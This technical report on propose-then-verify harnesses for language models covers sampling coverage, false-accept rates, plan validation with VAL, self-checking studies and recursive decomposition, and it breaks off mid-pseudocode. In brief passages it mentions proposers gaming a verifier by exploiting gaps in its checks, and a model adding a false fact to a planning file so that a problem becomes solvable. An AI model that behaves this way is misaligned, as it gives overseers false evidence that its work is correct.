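# Propose-then-verify harnesses for language models: splitting problems into parts and checking answers by forward simulation

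## What a propose-then-verify harness is and when it should help

A propose-then-verify harness is a program around a language model that asks the model for candidate answers, tests each candidate by running it, and returns the failures to the model for another try. For example, a simulator can carry out the actions of a plan one at a time, a computer can execute a program on test inputs, and a physics solver can compute how a proposed part would bend. A recursive harness also splits the problem into parts and applies the same loop to each part. Generate-and-test methods are nearly as old as research on artificial intelligence. Language models made them applicable to more problems, because a model will produce a candidate for almost any problem that someone can write down. Much of the difficulty is then in telling good candidates from bad ones.

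A language model takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), assigns a probability to every possible next token, and writes text by sampling one token after another. Liu (2026) gives this definition in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, along with the popular formula "agent = model + harness". The harness is everything in the system except the model. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a source-code study of eleven coding agents, dates the phrase "harness engineering" to February 2026. In Anthropic's documentation, cited in *What makes a harness a harness* (2026), Claude Code is the harness and Claude is the model inside it. A harness controls several things, including what the model sees, which tools it may call, when validation runs and when execution may stop (*Natural-Language Agent Harnesses*, 2026).

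The proposer is the model, or the model call, that produces a candidate. The verifier accepts or rejects the candidate, and can be a simulator, a test suite, a proof checker or another model call. Forward simulation means running a candidate from start to finish and comparing the result with what the problem requires or what someone observed. If the candidate is itself a model of some environment, the harness checks it by replay, feeding recorded actions through the candidate and comparing its predictions with the record.

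In this report, an oracle is a verifier whose verdict the harness treats as true, whether or not it is. A sound verifier never accepts a wrong answer. Every harness has an oracle, since something has to end the loop, but few have a sound verifier. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), an early study of drawing thousands of answers to the same problem, points out that unit tests treat code as a black box and cover less than a proof checker does. They can therefore pass a wrong program (a false accept) or reject a correct one (a false reject).

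Liu describes Rethlas, a current harness for research mathematics. A generation agent writes a candidate proof as a list of lemmas, and a verification agent checks it. The verifier starts each check with a fresh context, so it sees the proof but not the reasoning behind it. The loop ends only when the verifier's report lists no critical errors and no gaps. The generator can also split the goal into subgoals, try competing splits in parallel, and use whatever blocked all of them to plan the next round. On one problem about algebraic groups, GPT-5.5 Pro alone gave a wrong proof, while GPT-5.5 inside Rethlas gave a correct one in 44 minutes. This is a selected example, so it doesn't show how often Rethlas succeeds. The verifier is also a language model that reads the proof without executing anything, so its acceptance is weaker evidence than a proof checker's.

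### The loop

In outline, a recursive harness with forward simulation looks like this:

```
solve(problem, depth):
    feedback = none
    repeat at most R times:
        if depth > 0 and the problem needs splitting:
            parts     = split(problem, feedback)
            answers   = [solve(part, depth - 1) for each part]
            candidate = combine(answers)
        else:
            candidate = propose(problem, feedback)
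        outcome  = simulate(candidate)
        mismatch = compare(outcome, what the problem requires)
        if mismatch is empty:
            return candidate
        feedback = mismatch
    return failure
```

The harness decomposes a problem by using `split` to break it into sub-problems and `combine` to build an answer from their answers. The recursion depth is the number of levels of sub-problems that may themselves be split and delegated. At depth zero, the harness only proposes answers and checks them.

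The single comparison in the code serves as a local check inside a part, where it tests one sub-answer before anything else uses it, and as the final check at the top level, where it tests the assembled answer. Many real harnesses have only the final check, often because nobody knows how to define a correct part.

This loop gives the model feedback after a failed try, whereas plain resampling starts every try from the same prompt. The feedback can be as brief as the word "failed" or as specific as a plan validator's report of the first action that could not run.

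### Why checking can be easier than finding

One example is the problem of finding a whole number x from 0 to 34 whose square leaves remainder 4 when divided by 35. Checking a candidate takes one multiplication and one division. The square of 12 is 144, which equals 4 × 35 + 4, so 12 passes. Without further insight, finding an answer means trying values one by one, and finding every answer means trying all 35.

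Since 35 is 5 × 7, a number leaves remainder 4 on division by 35 exactly when it leaves remainder 4 on division by both 5 and 7, so the problem splits into two. Modulo 5 (keeping only remainders on division by 5), the squares of 0 to 4 are 0, 1, 4, 4, 1, so x must leave remainder 2 or 3. Modulo 7, the squares of 0 to 6 are 0, 1, 4, 2, 2, 4, 1, so x must leave remainder 2 or 5. This takes 5 + 7 = 12 tests instead of 35. The formula 21a + 15b, reduced modulo 35, combines a remainder a modulo 5 with a remainder b modulo 7. The four pairs of remainders give 2, 12, 23 and 33, and all four pass the forward check on the original problem.

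The saving grows quickly with the number of parts, because the direct search multiplies their sizes while the split search adds them. With a further factor of 11, the direct search covers 385 values and the split search covers 23.

All four answers are correct solutions to the problem as stated. But suppose someone picked 12, squared it, and published only the remainder, 4. The forward check cannot show that they picked 12, because 2, 23 and 33 give the same remainder. Singling out 12 requires another observation, such as that x is even and greater than 5. The same problem arises whenever a harness uses forward simulation to work out what happened rather than just to find an answer that works.

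The example also depends on a correct split. With a modulus of 36, a careless split would be 6 × 6. The square of 4 is 16, which leaves remainder 4 when divided by 6, so x = 4 passes the local check in both parts. But 16 is not 4 modulo 36, so the assembled answer is wrong even though every local check is sound, and only the final check catches the error. The split should have been 4 × 9, whose factors share no divisor greater than 1.

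Checking an answer is not always easier than producing one. Anyone with two large primes can multiply them, but it is very hard to confirm from the product alone that it has exactly two prime factors. The usual remedy is to require more from the proposer, in this case the factors themselves, which makes checking far easier. A harness designer can often do the same by requiring a full plan instead of a claim that a plan exists, or a proof instead of a theorem. This is harder for some requirements. For example, a test suite can't establish that a program is correct on every input if there are infinitely many inputs, because it tries only a handful of them.

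### Coverage and false accepts

Suppose each try is right with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of k tries is right is then

1 − (1 − p)^k.

Averaged over a set of problems, this is coverage, the share of problems for which at least one candidate is right, whether or not the harness picks it. With p = 0.01, it takes 69 tries to have a 50% chance of at least one right candidate, and about 300 to have a 95% chance. The basic reason to use a harness is that a model that is wrong on nearly every try can still return a right answer nearly always, if it gets enough tries and has a sound verifier that takes little compute to run.

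Without such a verifier, coverage is hard to use. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, reports that repeated samples from Llama-3-8B-Instruct contained a right answer for 98% of a set of competition mathematics problems, while the accuracy of a majority vote over the samples stayed near 43%. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, call this difference the identifiability gap.

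Now let the verifier pass each wrong answer with probability f and never reject a right one. The share of accepted answers that are right is

p / (p + (1 − p)f).

With p = f = 0.01, about half of the accepted answers are right. Out of 10,000 candidates, 100 are right and all of them pass; 9,900 are wrong and 99 of those pass too. The verifier catches 99% of errors, but the share of accepted answers that are right depends on f relative to p. To make 99% of accepted answers right at p = 0.01, f has to fall to about one in ten thousand.

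More tries do not change this share. If a harness picks at random among accepted candidates, Iyengar gives its exact success rate as this share multiplied by the chance that the verifier accepts any candidate. At p = f = 0.01 and 300 tries, coverage is 95%, but the harness returns a right answer only 50% of the time. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan had already argued in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) that false accepts cap accuracy no matter how much compute is used. They found that when wrong answers are penalized, the best number of attempts is often below ten.

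False rejects mostly waste time when many tries remain, but they lose correct answers when there are few. In Iyengar's data on software repair, filtering a single attempt through a model that judges patches cut the share of resolved issues from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the filter rejected correct patches and there were no further attempts to replace them.

The value of f depends on the proposer as well as the verifier. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, Iyengar found that the original tests passed 1.5% of wrong programs from Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31% of wrong programs from the much stronger GPT-4o. Presumably a strong model's wrong programs are nearly correct, and a small test suite doesn't cover the cases where they fail. f rises further when the proposer games the verifier, which means getting a candidate accepted by exploiting a gap in the check instead of solving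 the problem.

Retries can also increase the number of false reports of success when the check is weak. In a map-publishing system that *Selecting and Composing Agent Design Patterns* (2026) examines, retrying failed steps without inspecting the final map raised the number of scenario families ending in a false report of success from eight to ten. With retries, two more runs got past an early failure that would have stopped them and produced a bad map that nothing checked.

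### Chains of steps

Decomposition helps most clearly when an answer is a chain of steps that must all be right. If a chain has 20 steps and each is right with probability 0.9, the unchecked chain succeeds with probability 0.9^20, about 12%. With a sound local check and up to three tries per step, a step fails only if all three tries fail, which has probability 0.1^3 = 0.001. The chain then succeeds with probability 0.999^20, about 98%.

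If the local check has a false-accept rate of 0.2, an accepted step is right with probability 0.9/(0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2), about 0.978. The chance that 20 steps are all right is then 64%, even with unlimited retries. It is also 64% with a limit of three tries per step, so allowing more tries adds almost nothing.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, prove the general version. Let ρ bound the chance that the check rejects a candidate, α bound the share of accepted steps that are wrong, R be the retry limit and N the number of steps. The chain then succeeds with probability at least

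[(1 − ρ^R)(1 − α)]^N.

Retries shrink only the term with ρ. To guarantee 95% success over 20 steps, α must stay below about 0.26%, which in the running example requires a false-accept rate under about 2.3%. Over 200 steps, the limit on α is ten times lower. This is a worst-case guarantee, and a system that can detect and repair earlier mistakes may do better.

The table compares several arrangements of the 20-step chain, on the assumption that later steps never repair a wrong step or behave differently because of one.

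| Arrangement | Runs that end with a right chain | Expected step calls |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 12% | 20 |
| Sound final check, restart until a chain passes | 100% | 164 |
| Sound local checks, up to three tries per step | 98% | 22 |
| Final check only, f = 0.2 | 41% | 67 |
| Local checks only, f = 0.2 | 64% | 22 |
| Local and final checks, f = 0.2 for each | 90% | 30 |

The gap between 22 and 164 calls comes from how much work must be redone after a bad step. With local checks, the harness repeats only that step, which adds one call (20/0.9 in total, with no cap on tries). With only a final check, it has to redo the whole chain, and it needs about eight complete chains to get a good one. At 40 steps, the totals are about 44 and 2,700 calls.

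Local checking requires more checks, though, about 22 compared with about eight for final checking. If every check uses the same amount of compute, local checking still uses less in total until a check takes roughly ten times as much as a step call. When each step is already 99.9% reliable, an unchecked chain of 20 steps succeeds 98% of the time, so local checks can add little. The row with both checks is perhaps the most useful for design. It shows that two mediocre checks do much better together than either does alone, provided that they don't miss the same errors.

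When an answer can't be checked, agreement between repeated samples can be used instead. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) splits the 20-disk Towers of Hanoi puzzle into its more than a million single moves. For each move, the system sampled answers until one led every other by k votes. If there is only one rival answer, the right one wins with probability p^k/(p^k + (1 − p)^k), where p is the probability that a sample is right. In the 20-step example, requiring a lead of three gives a 97% chance of getting every step right, with about 75 calls. The system finished the puzzle without an error, using small models. But voting needs the right answer to be the most common one, and the system was given the division into steps, which is easy to find for this puzzle.

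### What the formulas leave out

The coverage formula treats tries as independent and problems as equally hard. Suppose a model solves half of its problems with probability 0.5 per try and never solves the other half. Its average success rate is 0.25, for which the formula gives 94% coverage at ten tries, but true coverage is just under 50%. Bay and Yearick prove that the formula never underestimates coverage when given an average success rate. Iyengar measured the gap on 128 mathematics problems. The average solve rate of 27% implies 96% coverage at ten tries, but the measured rates for individual problems gave 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of them. Adding a second model does not necessarily help, because two models' solve rates on these problems correlated at 0.80.

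Low first-try accuracy is, by itself, a poor predictor of how much retries will help. In arithmetic tests by Liu and colleagues, a small model's success rate on three-digit addition in base 7 rose from 8% on the first try to 98% within 32 attempts. On base-7 multiplication with seven or more digits, the same model solved no problems within 32 attempts.

Verifiers also repeat their mistakes. Of the 11,015 wrong mathematics answers that Iyengar examined, a third were accepted by at least six of eight judging models. Taking a majority of nine judgments on mathematics raised the acceptance of wrong answers by 5% and of right answers by under 3%, so the extra calls were useless or slightly harmful. The same procedure cut the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, so a designer has to measure whether extra judgments help.

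Feedback can break the independence assumption in the other direction. A good error message should make the next try better, but a misleading one may keep the proposer on a bad idea. Liu and colleagues' proof excludes retries that use feedback.

The chain formulas also apply only if the decomposition is correct, and the 6 × 6 split of 36 shows what happens when it is not. A similar failure occurs in ordinary reasoning. *Locally Sound, Globally Insufficient* (2026) examines 2,598 model responses to multi-step inference questions. In 145 of them, every step was sound, so a step-by-step verifier would pass them, but the response failed as a whole. In 51 of these, the reasoning did not properly address the question. In the other 94, it addressed the question but did not support the final answer.

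Parts can also pass their own checks and still conflict with each other. *Locally Coherent, Globally Incoherent* (2026) describes a case in which one model estimated the probability of a statement and another estimated the probability of its negation. The estimates were 0.84 and 0.89, though the two must sum to 1. Checking each estimate separately could not reveal the error, so the `combine` step needs its own test for constraints that span several parts.

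### Checking partial answers and backtracking

*On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation* (Botta, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an exact theory of how many extra model calls are needed when checking waits for a complete answer. The task is to produce a string that satisfies a constraint and that the model could have written. The paper focuses on a process verifier, which takes the beginning of a string and determines whether any continuation would satisfy the constraint.

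Without a process verifier, the task can be intractable even for simple constraints. In one construction, a string of D bits must contain an even number of ones. The model writes the first D − 1 bits at random and then chooses the last bit to make the count odd, except after one hidden sequence. A call on any other sequence only rules out that sequence, so every algorithm needs at least 2^(D−1) expected calls in the worst case. In another construction, the model picks each bit by a fair coin flip, but the constraint encodes the knapsack problem (choosing weights that add up to a given total). This makes generation NP-hard, although checking a finished string is easy.

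A perfect process verifier can greatly reduce the number of model calls needed. Suppose the model picks each of D bits at random and only the all-zeros string is acceptable. Finding that string takes an expected D × 2^D calls when checking only complete strings, but 2D when checking after every token. For D = 20, that is about 21 million calls versus 40. The calculation is the same as for the 20-step chain, with p = 0.5 instead of 0.9.

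A process verifier, however, is much stronger than a forward simulation of the steps so far. Simulating the first ten actions of a plan can show that they are legal, but not whether the plan can still reach its goal from there, which is what a process verifier determines. For the knapsack constraint, a perfect process verifier would make generation easy, so computing its answers must be as hard as the original problem. The theory shows how much such a verifier helps but leaves open how to obtain one.

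In practice people train an approximate verifier, and then it helps to be able to backtrack. Botta and colleagues tested a procedure that allows a limited number of backtracks. When the verifier rejects the text so far, the procedure erases the last few tokens, rewrites them with the model's most likely choices, and continues. They trained a small model on strings of balanced brackets and collected beginnings of strings that it tended to complete incorrectly. From those beginnings, ordinary sampling produced a valid string 33% of the time. Forcing one backtrack of a single token raised that to 37%, and forcing one of eight tokens raised it to 79%, so the errors evidently began several tokens before they became visible. With a simple trained verifier and four backtracks of six tokens each, the rate was 92%.

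The gain was smaller on a more realistic task, writing test cases for a Python function with the 7-billion-parameter model CodeLlama. The share of requested test cases that were distinct and correct rose from 66% to 71%. With a verifier that returned random scores, the share stayed at 66%, so the improvement came from the verifier's information, not from rewriting itself. With a limit of four backtracks, using them only when the verifier was very confident of an error gave 71%, compared with 68% at the ordinary threshold.

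Small verifier errors can still add up over a long answer. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) constructs a case in which the verifier overrates a partial answer by a factor of 1 + ε whenever that answer ends in one particular letter. Choosing letter by letter with this verifier distorts the output distribution, and the distortion grows at least in proportion to ε times the square root of the length until it is large. The paper's remedy, VGB, generates answers by a random walk on the tree of partial answers. Each move adds a piece or erases one, with probabilities that depend on the verifier's scores. Because the walk can erase earlier choices in response to later scores, errors of this kind need not accumulate with length. The outer retry in the pseudocode above serves the same purpose, since it can reopen the split and the parts that had already passed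 when the final check fails.

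## Planning problems checked by a plan simulator

The simplest design leaves the problem whole and uses a sound simulator to check the complete answer. Researchers have studied it most closely on classical planning problems, because a short program can run any proposed plan and check whether it works.

### A plan and its validator

A classical planning problem consists of an initial state, a set of actions and a goal. A state is a list of the facts that are true at one moment. Each action has preconditions (facts that must hold before it can run) and effects (facts that it makes true or false). A plan is a sequence of actions, and it is valid if each action's preconditions hold when it runs and the final state satisfies the goal. Researchers usually write these problems in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), using one file to define the domain's actions and another for the particular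 problem.

The standard example is Blocksworld, in which a hand moves blocks one at a time between stacks on a table. A block is clear if nothing is on top of it and the hand is not holding it. There are four actions:

| Action | Preconditions | Effects |
|---|---|---|
| Pick up x | x is on the table and clear; the hand is empty | The hand holds x |
| Put down x | The hand holds x | x is on the table and clear; the hand is empty |
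| Unstack x from y | x is on y and clear; the hand is empty | The hand holds x; y is clear |
| Stack x on y | The hand holds x; y is clear | x is on y and clear; y is not clear; the hand is empty |

Suppose that block C sits on A, while A and B stand on the table. The goal is to have A on B and B on C. A model proposes six actions: unstack C from A, put down C, pick up A, stack A on B, pick up B, stack B on C. The validator runs them in order:

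| Step | Action | Preconditions | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unstack C from A | Hold | The hand holds C; A and B are on the table |
| 2 | Put down C | Hold | A, B and C are on the table |
| 3 | Pick up A | Hold | The hand holds A; B and C are on the table |
| 4 | Stack A on B | Hold | A is on B; B and C are on the table |
| 5 | Pick up B | Fail: B is not clear | (the run stops) |

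The harness then sends the model a message such as "the fifth action, pick up B, is invalid because B must be clear, and it is not clear after the fourth action". If the plan had ended after the fourth action, every action would have been legal, but B would not be on C, so the harness would report that the plan does not reach the goal. A valid plan builds the tower from the bottom by putting C down, stacking B on C, and then stacking A on B. The two halves of the goal interfere with each other, which is one reason to check the plan as a whole.

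The usual validator is VAL, written for the International Planning Competition. VAL goes through a plan once, so checking is fast even for plans of a thousand steps. Finding a plan can be much harder, since the general problem is PSPACE-complete (most computer scientists believe such problems are harder than any in NP).

### The LLM-Modulo framework

*LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) turns this loop into a general design. A language model proposes a plan, and a bank of critics checks it. Hard critics test correctness, using VAL for planning problems and unit tests or simulators elsewhere. Soft critics judge qualities such as style, and can themselves be language models. Another model call can translate the plan into the format each critic needs. A controller combines the criticisms into a new prompt, and the loop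 repeats until every hard critic accepts the plan or the harness reaches its limit on attempts.

A critic can reject a plan, name one error, list every error, or suggest a change to the plan. People stay out of this inner loop, partly because someone who keeps correcting a language model can end up supplying the answer without noticing. Instead, an expert helps write the domain model once per domain, and the user clarifies the goal once per problem.

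Kambhampati and colleagues argue that any guarantee comes from the hard critics alone. The harness returns only plans that those critics accepted, so if the critics are sound, every returned plan must be valid, however strong or weak the model that proposed it. A program that picked actions at random would give the same guarantee, although it would almost never return a plan. The model's quality determines how often the harness succeeds and how many tries it needs.

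The paper also made the empirical claim that language models can neither plan nor check plans by themselves. On average, only about 12% of GPT-4's plans ran without errors and reached the goal. Performance fell further in Mystery Blocksworld, which replaces the names of actions and facts with unrelated words. Renaming makes no difference to a classical planner, so Kambhampati and colleagues concluded that the models were probably retrieving imperfectly memorized plans. They also argued that a system that takes constant time to produce each token can't be doing principled reasoning. With VAL checking the plans, success reached 82% in Blocksworld within 15 rounds and 70% in Logistics (delivering packages by truck and plane), but only about 10% in Mystery Blocksworld.

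Kambhampati and colleagues acknowledge that where a classical planner applies, it can solve these problems with orders of magnitude less computation. They see the framework as most useful for problems that are hard to state in a planner's language, such as travel requests in ordinary prose. On a travel benchmark, a loop of up to ten rounds raised success about sixfold, even with a model as weak as GPT-3.5 Turbo.

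### Self-checks compared with sound checks

The best-known evidence against self-checking comes from *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2024). The study tested GPT-4 on 100 problems from each of four sets: the two versions of Blocksworld, Game of 24 (combining four numbers with arithmetic to make 24) and graph coloring (coloring the points of a network so that no two connected points match). In one condition, GPT-4 judged and criticized its own answers for up to 15 rounds. In others, a sound program checked the answers and gave feedback in varying detail. In the simplest condition, re-asking, the harness kept sending only the original prompt until the sound program accepted an answer.

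The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

| Condition | Game of 24 | Graph coloring | Blocksworld | Mystery Blocksworld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One try | 5 | 16 | 40 | 4 |
| GPT-4 checks itself | 3 | 2 | 55 | 0 |
| Sound check, feedback "wrong" | 36 | 38 | 60 | 10 |
| Sound check, first error named | 38 | 37 | 87 | 8 |
| Sound check, all errors listed | – | 34 | 83 | 6 |
| Re-asking, 15 tries | 28 | 40 | 68 | 9 |
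| Re-asking, 25 tries | 42 | 44 | 72 | 14 |

Self-checking lowered the score on three of the four sets, mostly because GPT-4 rejected correct answers. In a separate test of its judgment, GPT-4 rejected 113 of 118 correct colorings and 100 of 103 correct Mystery plans. A harness that rejects correct answers this often tends to run out of rounds and end with a later, wrong answer. In Game of 24, GPT-4 sometimes computed that an expression equaled 24 and still marked it wrong. GPT-4 was a better judge in Blocksworld, where self-checking raised the score, but it still accepted 64 of 345 wrong plans.

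Much of the benefit of a sound verifier remained when the model was asked again without feedback. In Game of 24, the best feedback condition gained 33 points over a single try, and 15 rounds of re-asking gained 23. In graph coloring, re-asking gained slightly more than any kind of feedback. In Mystery Blocksworld, it gained five points, compared with six for the best feedback condition. Re-asking uses fewer tokens because the prompt doesn't grow with every failure. With 25 tries, it scored higher than every feedback condition on all three problem sets. Stechly and colleagues concluded that the gains came largely from having enough guesses and a sound verifier.

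The Blocksworld results don't fit this conclusion well. The model solved 87% of problems when told the first error in its plan, compared with 60% when told only whether the plan was correct and 68% with 15 rounds of re-asking. On 100 problems, gaps of this size are unlikely to be chance. Listing all the errors was no better than naming one. Presumably the first broken precondition shows the model where to change its plan, whereas learning that 1 + 1 + 4 + 6 equals 12 hardly narrows the search for an expression that makes 24.

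More recent work also suggests the content of feedback can matter a lot. *Structured Feedback Improves Repair in an LLM Agent Loop* (2026) compared kinds of feedback in TextWorld, a set of text-adventure games, with at most four model calls per game. Adding the location of the failure to the raw error message helped little. Adding a list of the allowed alternatives raised the number of games won from 14 to 36 out of 50 for a Qwen model, and from 8 to 29 for a Llama model. On a subset of 15 games, doubling the number of calls while sending only raw error messages won no additional games. In the three-block example, the equivalent would be to add that after step 4 the only legal actions are to unstack A from B or to pick up C. A validator can compute this list easily, so there is little reason to leave it out.

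The finding that models can't check their own plans has also weakened. Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique*, had Gemini 1.5 Pro check its plans in writing as a validator would, by taking each action in turn, looking up its preconditions, testing them and writing out the resulting state. On problems with three to five blocks, success rose from 49.8% to 85.5%, and to 89.3% when the model took a majority vote over five checks. The same loop with VAL as the checker reached 91.5%. The step-by-step simulation was crucial, since removing the domain definition and the instructions for checking each action from the prompt lowered success on problems with up to seven blocks from 79.5% to 57.5%, barely better than a single try.

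The model is still not a sound verifier. Most of its remaining errors were invalid plans that it accepted, and VAL still led by 13 points on problems with up to seven blocks.

### Reasoning models in the loop

In October 2024, Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in Strawberry Fields*, tested OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini, early models that wrote long hidden reasoning before answering. Without a loop, o1-preview solved 97.8% of a standard set of 600 small Blocksworld problems, on which the best earlier model had managed 62.6%. They therefore tested the loop on their five hardest sets:

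| Test set | Problems | o1-preview alone | o1-preview in the loop | o1-mini alone | o1-mini in the loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld, plans of 20 or more steps | 110 | 23.6% | 98.2% | 0.9% | 10% |
| Sokoban (pushing boxes onto targets) | 55 | 12.7% | 43.6% | 10.9% | 12.7% |
| Graph coloring, 20 points | 50 | 64% | 94% | 50% | 84% |
| Travel planning | 180 | 10% | 65% | 1.7% | 41.1% |
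| Trip planning, 10 cities | 200 | 4% | 15.5% | 1% | 3.5% |

These are large gains, but the comparison is with a single try, so it doesn't separate the effect of feedback from that of extra tries. On Blocksworld, the loop took seven rounds and solved 98.2% of the problems. The coverage formula gives a rough comparison: seven independent tries, each with a 23.6% chance of success, would solve at most about 85%, so the feedback probably helped.

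The loop also raised o1-preview's total cost for the five sets from about $320 to $1,370. A cheap model can be the better proposer when checking costs little. On a calendar-scheduling test, GPT-4o-mini solved 97% of problems for $2.48 with up to 50 rounds, while o1-mini solved 94% for $2.70 with a single try.

On several of these tasks, the loop adds little for later models. GPT-4 solved 5% of its Game of 24 problems in one try. *interwhen* (Bhat, Ekbote and colleagues, 2026) reports that Qwen3-30B, a fairly small open model, scored 96.1% on a version of the game in a loop where the model criticizes its own answers. The paper's own system, which runs coded checks on the reasoning while the model is still writing it, reached 97.2% with about half the tokens. The system is a successor to LLM-Modulo, and Kambhampati is a co-author of the paper.

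A feedback loop seems to add most when the model is sometimes right and sometimes wrong, and little when it is nearly always one or the other. *Towards Reliable and Robust LLM Planning* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, with up to five rounds of feedback built on VAL. Its success rate rose from 99.1% to 100% in Blocksworld and from 43.3% to 65.5% in Mystery Blocksworld. GPT-4o, which does not reason at length before answering, gained 34 percentage points in Blocksworld but under four in Mystery Blocksworld, where it had solved nothing without feedback.

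Results on agent tasks are similar. On VitaBench, a benchmark of everyday service tasks, the checks of Bhat and colleagues added 6.0 points for Claude Haiku 4.5, 4.3 for GPT-5.4 Mini and 2.7 for the stronger GPT-5.4. Good checks can also matter more than the choice of model. *TriFlow* (2025) reached 91.1% with the older GPT-4o and up to eight rounds of refinement, on the same 180 travel problems where o1-preview reached 65% in a loop. TriFlow also has separate retrieval and planning stages, so its higher score isn't due to the loop alone.

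The timing of the checks also matters. Bhat and colleagues solved 97.9% of a set of maze problems by checking partial reasoning, and 88.8% by checking only final answers, with the same checks and up to four attempts in both cases.

### Can language models plan?

Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) most directly test the claim in the 2024 paper's title, in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*. They generated 360 new problems in eight domains from the 2023 planning competition, including Blocksworld problems with up to 477 blocks. Each model had one attempt per problem and no tools, and VAL checked the plans. The classical planners had 30 minutes per problem.

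Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 problems, against 234 for the best classical planner. GPT-5 solved 205, GPT-4.1 solved 20 and GPT-3.5 solved none. When random strings replaced all the names, Gemini 3.1 Pro still solved 231. Memory may explain part of that result, because in four of the domains the model's reasoning often identified the familiar puzzle behind the random names. But in the other four it never did, and the model solved only seven fewer problems in total than with the original names.

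Some models even find the shortest plans. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues, 2026) reports that Gemini 3 Pro produced optimal plans for Blocksworld problems with over 100 goal blocks. Beyond about 25 goal blocks, the classical planner LAMA failed or returned plans with more and more unnecessary steps. But Gemini solved only about 58% of the problems in that series, and it failed more often as the problems grew.

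The general claim that language models can't plan is therefore false, though it fairly described the models that Kambhampati and colleagues had tested. Their argument from constant time per token fails for reasoning models, which can write more tokens when a problem is harder. Gemini 3.1 Pro used its full allowance of 65,536 reasoning tokens on some of the renamed problems. The claim could be defended if it were restricted to models that answer without such reasoning, and Valmeekam and colleagues do treat o1 as a new kind of model. But it would then not cover the models that now do best at planning.

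The argument about guarantees is unaffected, because Gemini 3.1 Pro failed on 115 of the 360 problems and someone who wants to know which plans to trust still needs VAL or a similar validator. Corrêa and colleagues discard every plan that VAL rejects, which amounts to a loop with one round. Since they allowed no retries, their results don't show how many of the 115 a full loop would recover.

### What a valid plan does not guarantee

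VAL is sound only relative to the domain model it receives. Suppose the Blocksworld file left out the rule that a block must be clear before the hand can pick it up. The faulty plan from the beginning of this section would then pass. At step 5 the hand would lift B with A still on top, at step 6 it would place B on C, and the final state would satisfy the goal. VAL would have applied the rules correctly, but a real robot might drop A.

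Language models can help write these files, and they make similar mistakes. *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a Logistics problem that lists the package, the truck and both locations correctly but omits the road between the locations. A planner then finds no solution, and its feedback leads the model to add the missing connection. If there were no such road, the same procedure could add a false fact just to make the problem solvable.

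Another approach is to test the domain model against plans known to be valid, as *Model Space Reasoning as Search in Feedback Space for Planning Domain Generation* (2026) does with VAL. If VAL rejects one of these plans, the domain file may contain a wrong precondition or lack an effect. This catches rules that are too strict, but VAL still accepts every valid plan when the file is only missing a precondition, so only invalid plans would expose that error.

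A validator also can't show that no plan exists. Valmeekam and colleagues gave o1-preview 100 Blocksworld problems with impossible goals. The model identified 27 as unsolvable and wrote out a full plan for 54. VAL would reject all 54 plans, but the harness would then retry until it reached its limit and report the same failure as for a hard but solvable problem. Telling the two cases apart requires a planner that can search exhaustively.

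A plan can be valid and reach the stated goal without being what the user wanted, sometimes because the rules are incomplete. In a customer-service test by Bhat and colleagues, the written policy allowed a data top-up of at most 2 GB, but the task required exactly 2 GB. With checks derived from the policy alone, the score was 42%. Adding rules learned from a few sample runs raised it to 71%.

The gap is also large in travel planning. *TREK* (2026) tested agents on 533 solvable trip-planning tasks. The best performer, GPT-5.6, produced physically executable plans on 86.3% of tasks, but its plans met all of the traveler's explicit and implicit needs on only 50.7%. On at least a third of the tasks, therefore, its plan could be carried out but left out something the traveler needed, such as a city they had asked to visit. A harness can check for the city if someone writes it into the goal. Unstated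 needs are harder to check because the validator has nothing to compare the plan with.

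## Recursive decomposition with checks made by a model

Classical planning problems come with a sound simulator, and a harness often doesn't need to split them. Many long reasoning problems, by contrast, consist of linked parts that a harness can solve one at a time, but no program can verify an answer by running it. A harness for such problems can use a language model to do the splitting, solving and checking. GPT-4's poor record at judging its own plans suggests that the checks will be the weak point.

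In *Recursive Decomposition with Dependencies for Generic Divide-and-Conquer Reasoning*, Hernández-Gutiérrez, Alakuijala and colleagues (2025) built an early harness of this kind around Llama 3 70B. One model call splits a problem, others solve the pieces, and another merges the answers. The splitting call labels each sub-problem so that later ones can refer to it, as in "Reverse the list: {P-1}". These references form a dependency graph that shows which answers each sub-problem needs before work on it can start.

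Splitting a problem improves accuracy only if the pieces are enough easier to make up for mistakes in splitting and merging. Suppose that 98% of splits and 97% of merges are right. If a model gets a hard problem right 50% of the time, but gets each of its four pieces right 95% of the time, splitting raises accuracy to about 77%. On an easy problem that the model gets right 97% of the time, splitting lowers accuracy to about 95%, even if each piece is right 99.9% of the time.

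Hernández-Gutiérrez and colleagues compared their harness with step-by-step reasoning that used a similar amount of computation on extra samples, and found that splitting helped only once the lists were long enough. When the task was to replace each word in a list with its length and then reverse the list, splitting began to help somewhere between five and seven words. When the task was to join one letter from each word, with no examples of that task in the prompt, it began to help somewhere between 10 and 20 words. The model often failed to correct wrong sub-answers when merging them, although the merging prompt told it that it could fix any mistakes it found.

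### How a Recursive Language Model works

Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025), in *Recursive Language Models*, designed a harness for prompts that are too long for a model's context window (the amount of text it can read at once). The harness stores the prompt as a variable in a Python session. The model then writes code that searches the prompt, cuts it into pieces and passes the pieces to new model calls. In outline, their Algorithm 1 is:

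```
rlm(prompt):
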